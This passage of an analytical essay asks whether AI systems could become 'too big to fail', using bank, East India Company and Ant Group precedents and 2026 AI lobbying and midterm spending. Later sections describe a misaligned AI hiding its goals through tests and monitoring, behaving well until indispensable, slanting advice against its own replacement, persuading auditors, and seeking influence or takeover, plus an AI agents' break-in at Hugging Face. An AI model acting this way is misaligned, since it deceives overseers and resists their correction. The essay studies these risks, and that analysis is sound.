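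The board uses the Basel indicators to draw up a list of about thirty global systemically important banks. Each must hold extra capital of 1 to 2.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a measure of its loans and investments that counts risky ones more heavily. The average surcharge is 1.4 per cent, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent that also applies to other banks. At the average surcharge, a bank with risk-weighted assets of $1,000 billion would need $59 billion of its owners' money instead of $45 billion, nearly a third more.

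Supervision also became more intensive. American regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, and large banks must write "living wills", plans for how the authorities could close them without a public rescue. Regulators call such a closure a resolution. Officials take control of the failing bank, make its shareholders and some of its lenders bear the losses, and keep its payments and deposits running. Resolution gave officials an alternative to paying for a rescue or accepting a chaotic bankruptcy, which had often been their only choices before these reforms.

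The board concluded that the reforms had made banks safer and had benefited society overall. One of its measures was how much more cheaply large banks could borrow than comparable companies, a rough sign of how strongly lenders expected a rescue. This advantage had fallen since its peak in the crisis, by between 9 and 350 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the studies the board reviewed. It was still at least as large as before the crisis, though some of it may have come from efficiencies of size. The board also said it could not be sure that the reforms had caused the fall.

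There was little evidence from actual failures. Between 2016 and the evaluation, authorities had put three nationally important banks through resolution, but no globally important ones. Governments had spent public money to support other banks, such as Monte dei Paschi in Italy and Nord/LB in Germany. The average globally important bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over forty jurisdictions, which would make it very hard to take apart over a weekend.

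Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that "too-big-to-fail is still with us" and that an earlier draft of the evaluation had undervalued capital. The draft treated capital mainly as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage reckless bets. Hellwig pointed out that a bank with plenty of capital also doesn't need to sell assets after a loss, and such sales push down prices and hurt other banks.

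The reforms are a problem for the third premise, whoever is right about how well they worked. After the reforms, the largest banks became less profitable compared with other banks and, on average, lost market share at home. Governments had made systemic importance a reason to regulate these companies more, but only after a crisis that cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

### Credit Suisse

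In March 2023, depositors were withdrawing their money from Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the global list of systemically important banks. Its capital ratio was about 14 per cent at the end of 2022, higher than the rules required. It also had a resolution plan, which the Swiss authorities had helped to prepare for this kind of crisis.

The Swiss authorities did not use the resolution plan for Credit Suisse. Over a weekend, they arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs. The government guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on the purchase. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that a resolution could have started an international financial crisis. The same fear had protected HSBC, and more than a decade of reforms meant to remove it had not done so.

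The reforms had some success. Regulators cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, the bank's services kept running, and UBS gave up the government guarantees that August without using the loss cover. But the rescue also left Switzerland with a single giant bank whose assets were about twice the country's annual output. If UBS failed, no Swiss bank would be large enough to take it over.

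The Swiss state still had power over Credit Suisse when the bank collapsed. The authorities ended its 167 years of independence in a weekend and issued an emergency decree so that shareholders could not vote on the sale. The years before the collapse are more troubling. Switzerland's financial regulator had opened case after case against the bank over failures in risk management and controls, and the bank had repeatedly promised to improve. The regulator had no power to fine it, and a harsher measure, such as restricting its business, might have frightened depositors into leaving sooner. A regulator in this position can supervise a bank closely, know it has serious problems, and still be unable to make it change.

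### Two giants that the state subdued

The English East India Company was much more powerful than any modern bank and much harder to replace. By the 1770s it had its own army and ruled Bengal, where millions may have died in the famine of 1770. In 1772 it ran short of money and asked the British government for help. The next year, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The act created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal and required the company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India.

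Parliament therefore rescued the company and regulated it in the same year, and the company's need for money gave Parliament the opportunity to regulate. In 1784, Parliament went further and set up a board of ministers to oversee the company's government of India. It was less successful at punishing abuses there. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for such abuses, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

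Real control took even longer, partly because letters between London and Calcutta could take half a year, so officials in India often acted first and explained later. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and all its commercial activities in the 1830s, but the company went on governing. It lost its rule of India only in 1858, after a huge rebellion and 85 years after the Regulating Act. Even then, the Crown kept most of the company's officials and soldiers and ruled through them. Britain could not easily have done without the organisation the company had built. The company had been under supervision for most of its rule, but this made little difference to the people it governed.

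China dealt with Ant Group much faster. Ant ran Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users, and also arranged loans on a vast scale. In late October 2020, it was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history when its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. Regulators summoned Ma, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start.

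In 2021, the authorities ordered Ant to become a financial holding company, subject to rules similar to those for banks. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. That month, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at less than $80 billion, down from more than $300 billion before the suspended sale. The government changed the company's owners, rules and business without interrupting Alipay, the service people depended on, so customers barely noticed.

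Ant had few of the protections an American company would have, since it could not expect a court to overrule the government and had no opposition party to take up its cause. But China's leaders seem to have reconsidered their wider campaign against technology companies as growth slowed and investors lost confidence. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a meeting to encourage private companies. Even a government that can absorb a loss of more than $200 billion in one company's value may hesitate to accept such losses repeatedly.

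### Escaping punishment and escaping supervision

These cases support a distinction between escaping punishment and escaping supervision. Large institutions and the people who run them often avoid punishment, as HSBC's employees and Hastings did. But none of these companies escaped supervision altogether, and most had more supervision after the crisis than before.

The difference is mostly in how much disruption each measure could cause. A conviction that might lead to a bank losing its licence threatens everyone who depends on the bank, while an inspector in its offices threatens hardly anyone, because the bank can keep operating. Officials who fear a disruption therefore have good reason to stop seeking such convictions but keep inspecting. For the third premise to hold, they would have to give up both. In these cases they did not, which is a serious weakness in the too-big-to-fail claim.

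These examples are limited to well-known companies that faced strong states, and a small country can do worse. In 1952, Guatemala began a land reform that took land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm that dominated its banana trade. Two years later, the CIA organised a coup, and the new government gave the land back. Historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered compared with fear of communism, but a country that relied on a foreign AI developer might well worry about something similar.

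Regulators can supervise a company without controlling it. HSBC and Credit Suisse both had regulators during their worst years. Effective regulation has to change what a company does, and by that standard the record is much less reassuring than the number of rules and inspectors suggests. Governments usually kept the legal power to intervene, but they often used it late.

Lina Khan, a law professor who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in an opinion article in autumn 2026 that existing laws already apply to AI companies. She was responding to proposals that these companies should largely regulate themselves. She wrote that product liability law covers dangerous products, negligence law covers careless companies, and consumer protection law can apply when businesses fail to take adequate precautions. Several judges have allowed lawsuits of this kind against AI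 companies to proceed past the first stage. Prosecutors can also take legal action against executives personally. Khan wanted them to do so over the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Khan's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments need new laws before they can act, but a weaker answer to the third premise, which concerns whether officials would use the laws they have. HSBC admitted breaking laws that had been in force for decades, yet prosecutors held back. Khan herself thinks that money in politics has distorted Congress, that judges go easy on corporate lawbreaking and that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. She also wants Congress to consider new laws that would require testing of advanced AI systems, set up independent supervision and break up the largest AI companies.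 These would matter because most of the existing laws she lists apply after someone has been harmed, and a lawsuit would be little use after a catastrophe.

Her proposal to hold executives personally responsible fits the HSBC case well. If prosecutors had charged three AI executives, the company could have replaced them without interrupting service to hospitals and banks. Investors may not consider executives so replaceable, since Nvidia's shares fell sharply when its chief executive left. But for most companies, punishing individuals should disrupt users much less than punishing the company.

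### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks are unusually dependent on the state. A bank needs a licence to operate, deposit insurance to reassure its customers, and access to the central bank for emergency loans and for settling payments. Officials can close it within days by withdrawing any of these. Continental could not have survived the summer of 1984 without public money, which is why the FDIC could dictate terms. The East India Company was in a similar position in 1773.

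A profitable AI developer may never need to ask for help. It has no equivalent of the central bank, and in most countries it needs no licence comparable to a bank's. The Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models in 2026. AI developers do depend on electricity, chips and data centres, which a government could restrict. But cutting off a data centre's power would stop safe and unsafe systems alike, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop a single line of business.

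The other difference is that a superintelligence could outthink its supervisors, whereas a bank's staff are roughly as able as the people who inspect it. Even so, bank supervisors miss a great deal. HSBC's staff hid the origin of payments for about a decade with methods as simple as deleting a country's name. Federal supervisors did not grasp how bad Continental's loans were until it was too late. West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario*, an opinion article from 2024, compares AI companies to a bank with much the same history, whose regulators also missed the signs. Regulators would probably have far more trouble with a superintelligence that was trying to deceive them.

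Human deception also tends to leave witnesses. HSBC's American compliance officers complained to head office about the altered payment messages as early as 2001, and an employee at Continental put her warning in writing. Their superiors ignored them, but investigators later had documents to find and people to question. A misaligned system could hide what it was doing without needing help from anyone who might object. Some evidence might survive in its logs or internal workings, but investigators would need to interpret it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems they had reason to trust.

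Governments also survived the mistakes they made with banks. HSBC's settlement came eleven years after the first warnings at the bank, and American authorities still had the power to change how it operated. Parliament took 85 years to end the East India Company's rule. Supervision that improves after each disaster can work tolerably well for banks, though some of those disasters do terrible harm. It would be useless against a superintelligence if the first disaster left the government unable to respond.

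## How an AI system or its owners could gain political protection

The fourth premise of the too-big-to-fail claim is that an AI system, or those who profit from it, can keep governments dependent on it. The owners might do this through ordinary lobbying, even if the system has no political aims of its own. A misaligned system might also protect itself by behaving well until people depend on it too much to remove it. There is plenty of evidence about lobbying, but deception on this scale is still mostly theoretical. Researchers have, however, tested one of the abilities it would need.

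### Owners who lobby for a profitable system

A profitable AI system can gain political protection without having political goals of its own, because its owners have a reason to protect it and the money to do so. They spend some of the profit on lobbyists and election campaigns. Officials who want that money, or fear that it will go to their opponents, weaken new rules or postpone them. The system then spreads further and earns more, which gives the owners more to spend on the next campaign.

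Such spending can pay off even if it rarely works. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer $10 billion, and $50 million of campaign spending lowers the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point. On average, the spending saves the developer $100 million, twice what it cost.

This argument assumes that the owners agree on what they want, that officials respond more to money than to voters, and that opponents cannot raise similar sums. It also assumes that the owners do not fear their own product. An owner who expected a system to kill everyone would have an obvious reason to stop defending it, unless a competitor seemed likely to build the same thing anyway.

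### What the industry's money bought in the 2026 midterms

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the plan was to follow the cryptocurrency industry's example by building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties.

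Donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the Leading the Future network $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both networks' spending and their results at a point when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

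| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One who lost was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her, depending on the estimate.

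The network concentrated on primaries, where it thought its money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its most prominent victory was over Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on Bores's side, so money alone can't explain his defeat. The victory also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and after protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

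Politicians who accept the AI industry's help may still oppose its positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear these voters more than the industry's money. But the voters may not have been thinking about superintelligence. HR NEWS attributes much of the opposition to data centres to electricity bills, and a politician can block a local data centre without restricting any model. A Gallup poll of September 2025, cited in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), is better evidence. It found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for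 AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

The industry can lose many elections and still prevent a federal law. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto. AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, so 41 of the 100 senators could stop it.

### The fight over state laws

While Congress was deadlocked, American states passed their own AI laws. Five states had passed important ones by August 2025, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*, a Bulgarian report based on one by Bloomberg. Technology companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop the states. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that Google had asked in March 2025 for a federal law that would override state laws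 on frontier models.

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to use a tax bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years. AI companies won something weaker in July, when Trump's AI plan gave federal agencies nonbinding guidance to keep AI funding away from states with overly restrictive rules. The administration was still seeking a single federal framework in spring 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

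The difficulty of passing a federal law works against the industry here, because overriding state AI laws would also take an act of Congress. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but his law is still due to take effect in January 2027. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the legislators behind major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help.

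State laws may still do little to control AI systems. The blogger Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a different one for its real decisions. If he is right, the law affected the company's documents more than its behaviour. A state would also struggle to stop a dangerous system running in a data centre outside its borders.

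### Growth and China as reasons to hold back

Some officials need no persuading from donors to oppose restrictions, because they already think restrictions would hurt the economy or help China. On 24 November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that a "reversal" of AI investment could cause a recession, as Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

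In August 2026, Sacks argued that testing models before release would slow American companies so badly that China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him, quotes the remark. Trump has also cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

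These statements suggest that some officials consider AI too strategically important to restrain. But the same administration suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. It lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Lobbying may be more effective in such talks than in Congress, because outsiders cannot see what companies offer or threaten.

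On 29 September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The accord might improve the companies' conduct, but it does not give the government the power to stop an AI system.

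Companies can also damage their own position by exaggerating how much the country needs them. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from a bailout. Officials who fear a crash have a reason to keep helping with building permits, energy and copyright. But OpenAI's 2025 remark about a government backstop made the idea explicit, and critics then treated even unrelated proposals from the company as requests for a bailout.

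Leicht compares OpenAI with the East India Company, which was too important for Britain to let fail. But he doubts that OpenAI has comparable protection, since AI is unpopular and the company employs few people, most of them in a state that rarely decides elections. His doubts are more convincing about bailouts than about restrictions on a model, because workers who rely on the model might oppose a ban even if they disliked the company.

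### A system that protects itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the most worrying form of self-protection, which he called the "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would retrain it or shut it down if they saw its real goals. As it becomes more capable, it may behave even better, because it has a clearer idea of what people want to see. Once nobody can stop it, it acts on its real goals.

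In a slow takeoff, the system might be able to keep its position without openly revolting. It could wait until ministries and banks relied on it and then, for example, give officials slanted advice about the risks of replacing it.

A good record is weak evidence that an AI system is safe unless officials would probably have caught a deceptive one. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that a system is secretly misaligned, and it works for ten years without an incident. If a misaligned system would have hidden its goals perfectly, their estimate should still be 10 per cent. But if it had a 20 per cent chance of giving itself away each year, it would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of going unnoticed for ten years, and officials could lower their estimate to about 1.2 per cent.

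For this to happen, the system needs lasting goals that its makers did not intend, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to use deception to get past both tests and monitoring. It also needs patience, but developers replace their models so often that a model waiting five years for the right moment would probably be replaced before then.

Its goals would therefore have to carry over to its successors, which might happen if a developer trained all its models in similar ways, or if a model helped build and shape the next one. Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. This would give evaluators some time to find a problem before it spread. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom.

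The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 drew attention to themselves, which a system waiting for a chance to act on hidden goals would be unlikely to do. But known incidents cannot rule out such a system, because one that had successfully hidden its goals would not appear among them.

### How persuasive AI already is

A system that wanted protection would probably have to win people over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement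 again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. They also moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, so the AI models' effect was about 13 points.

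The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it had replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

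Persuading these participants is very different from influencing a legislature. The participants heard from one persuader and gave their opinion immediately. A legislator hears from both sides, has party leaders and voters to consider, and casts votes that opponents may use in the next election. Sending five times as much text may also be less effective with a minister who reads one-page briefs. The AI models argued for these positions because the researchers told them to, so the experiments are evidence of persuasive ability, not of political aims.

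An auditor might be an easier target. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk of a misaligned AI influencing the people who audit it. An auditor may spend days questioning a system in writing, and one mistaken judgement could clear a dangerous model. Limiting the length and speed of the system's answers might help, but an AI limited this way was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Why developers asked for limits

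On 30 November 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wanted the government to have the power to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, but he considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposed global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

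These requests contradict the simplest version of the lobbying argument, in which owners always want their systems left alone. Some evidence suggests the alarm is genuine. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial delay when its American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

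There are also reasons for suspicion. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only two weeks earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Vice President JD Vance had already called the industry's requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

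Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. A law that costs $20 million a year to comply with would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but would use up all the revenue of a start-up with $20 million.

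In October, Sacks had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to the Korean opinion article *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* in OhmyNews. A higher threshold would spare most start-ups. But smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards, so the low threshold might be prudent as well as convenient for Anthropic.

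Another theory is that developers might accept federal standards in return for protection from lawsuits, like the protection Congress gave vaccine makers. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute suggests this in RedState but admits that there is "scant evidence" for it. But in the passages that Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that compliance should not protect companies from liability and that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws. Other developers may disagree. In 2025, Google argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

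The developers could easily be both frightened and self-interested. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The content of the rules matters more to the too-big-to-fail claim than the motives behind them. A law that let the government block training would make immunity less likely, even if Anthropic had selfish reasons for supporting it. But if the same law drove smaller developers out of business, users would have fewer alternatives like those that let the Pentagon give up Claude, and the remaining companies would be harder to remove.

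### Influence without immunity

Anthropic's experience suggests that political spending offers limited protection. The company gave about $40 million to Public First Action in the same election cycle in which the Pentagon removed its models and the Commerce Department suspended two of them. The donation was unlikely to please an administration that opposed strict rules, and a company with stronger connections might have fared better. But influence in Congress offers little protection when the president can act alone.

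Lobbying may only need to delay regulation if switching the system off keeps getting more disruptive. In the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for regulation in September, Congress passed no new law to control frontier models. That is a short time for a legislature, and The Business Times reports that the Democrats' victories and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely. But after several years of delay, hospitals and banks might oppose restrictions for their own reasons, and officials would find them harder to ignore than a super PAC.

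## Whether slow growth gives governments time to act

The too-big-to-fail claim assumes that capability and adoption can both grow for years without a jump, and that governments fail to act during those years. People who find a slow takeoff reassuring usually accept the first assumption and reject the second. If a slow takeoff leaves governments enough time to act despite the delays lobbyists cause, the lobbyists gain little. The first assumption could also be wrong, because capability might grow much faster than adoption. A system could then become dangerous before many people depended on it.

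### Why slow growth might protect people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that slow change offers protection. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because developers need time to turn a new AI method into a product, and firms then need time to adopt the product and reorganise around it. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before they saw much benefit.

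Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

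Narayanan and Kapoor think a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Competition can also reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and now leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators can learn from a shock too. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

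A long takeoff gives governments more chances to act, but it is much less useful if they soon lose the will to do so. Suppose officials have a 20 per cent chance each year of imposing effective regulation. Over ten years, the chance that they do so at least once is about 89 per cent. But the too-big-to-fail claim implies that the yearly chance shrinks as dependence grows. If it halves every year, from 20 per cent to 10 and then 5, the chance over the decade is only about 35 per cent, and most of that comes in the first three years.

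Governments have given up harmful technologies before, usually when the harm was visible and they had an alternative. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972, after it had devastated bald eagles and other birds, and farmers could buy other pesticides. By contrast, the major nuclear powers have never cut their arsenals below what they need to deter an attack. These cases fit the idea that governments find it hardest to give up what they cannot replace or what a rival also has.

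Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some exceptions to their optimism. Regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid. A company could also become so large that one of its accidents did catastrophic damage before carelessness hurt it in the market. They leave military AI out of their analysis. These exceptions are close to the embedded and strategic systems that the too-big-to-fail claim is about. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

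Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper disagreement is about superintelligence itself. They doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI tools of their own, so they expect people to stay in control. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to count against this, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that tests that ask for donations to charity prove little, because people often give willingly. The experiments therefore don't refute the prediction, but they make it look less likely to hold.

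A slow takeoff to superintelligence would give people years of practice with weaker systems, but it is unclear whether what they learned would apply to a system that could outthink them.

### How a good record can mislead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how people could wrongly conclude from years of experience that smarter AI is safer. In his scenario, early AI systems cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, and smarter systems do have fewer accidents. Meanwhile, large industries grow up around the technology, and sceptics lose credibility because their earlier warnings did not come true. Smarter systems continue to be safer until one is smart enough to hide its goals.

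The vested interests in this scenario can truthfully point to an excellent safety record, which makes them harder to argue with than a lobbyist defending an obviously harmful product.

Things could also go wrong without any system planning to take over. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that AI may get much better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure than what they actually want. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce reported crimes, and the AI might find that discouraging complaints works as well as preventing crime. Officials would correct such problems for a while, but the systems would eventually become too complex for people to correct without relying on more AI.

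Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether the changes were good. Some governments might try to slow AI down, but he expects they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

He also worries that some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake. Early on, their best strategy would be to be useful and appear harmless. Some would fail in alarming ways, and engineers would fix them. But if engineers were good at stopping small failures, governments might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into an expensive effort to reduce dependence on AI. The next failure might then involve so many automated systems at once that people could not recover.

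Christiano still considers a fast takeoff more dangerous than a slow one. He argues that a few extra years would not remove these problems, so his argument supports only part of the case against slow growth.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a summary of his book chapter, the researcher Kaj Sotala describes how an AI could gain control without escaping from anyone. In one scenario, the AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by rejecting it. In another, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have built too much around the systems and are enjoying the benefits. Sotala had already suggested in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that the incentive to give AI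 systems control grows as they make up more of the economy.

Competition between AI systems could give governments a clear warning sooner. A misaligned AI that expected a rival to move first might attempt a takeover before it was ready, even with a poor chance of success. But Sotala points out that a failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

These are scenarios rather than evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer to the ones that involve deception. They argue that progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception, and that engineers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to develop those tools, but it would not guarantee that the tools kept up or that anyone acted on the findings.

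### When a state needs its citizens less

As AI spreads, governments may also have less reason to act. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight in the army and run the courts and ministries. If AI took over these roles, citizens would lose much of their influence even if elections continued.

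A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason would be weaker if most of its money came from AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their people.

The same change could happen in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a coup. Automated forces might remove both risks while making protests easier to predict and stop. In the legal system, AI could draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand their rights.

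Kulveit and colleagues describe how a government might stop wanting to restrict AI systems, whereas people who make the too-big-to-fail claim usually assume that it wants to but fears the cost. Suppose AI companies paid 40 per cent of a government's revenue. Shutting down their systems for six months would cost the government a fifth of its annual revenue. Leaving the systems on might harm millions of people, but if those people paid little tax and could not protest effectively, the government would lose much less.

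Redistributing the profits would not necessarily solve this. If people lost their jobs to AI and lived on payments from the state, the state would gain a new kind of power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden," because it would fix an economic problem by making people rely more on a government that needed them less.

The economic figures they cite showed little sign of this process. Labour's share of American output had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. The comparison with oil states is also less discouraging than it sounds. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Other established democracies might cope equally well with AI profits. But a state with sufficiently capable AI might not need its citizens to staff its army and ministries,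 whereas Norway still does.

### Whether people would fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that accounts of gradual decline leave out the people who would resist it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers who lose their jobs to machines have often fought back. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over the use of AI.

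This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance but expect automated police and AI's influence over culture to weaken it. The disagreement is about whether people would resist while governments still needed their cooperation or wait until it no longer mattered.

Jedlička suggests that resistance could begin before superintelligence exists. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of superintelligence becomes strong enough to change how developers build AI or how governments regulate it. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Expecting superintelligence could instead prevent it, if the expectation led enough people to demand restrictions.

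This directly challenges the premise that governments will not act in time, because it gives voters a reason to demand action before anyone depends on the superintelligence. Voters' distrust of AI in the 2026 midterms gives this challenge some support.

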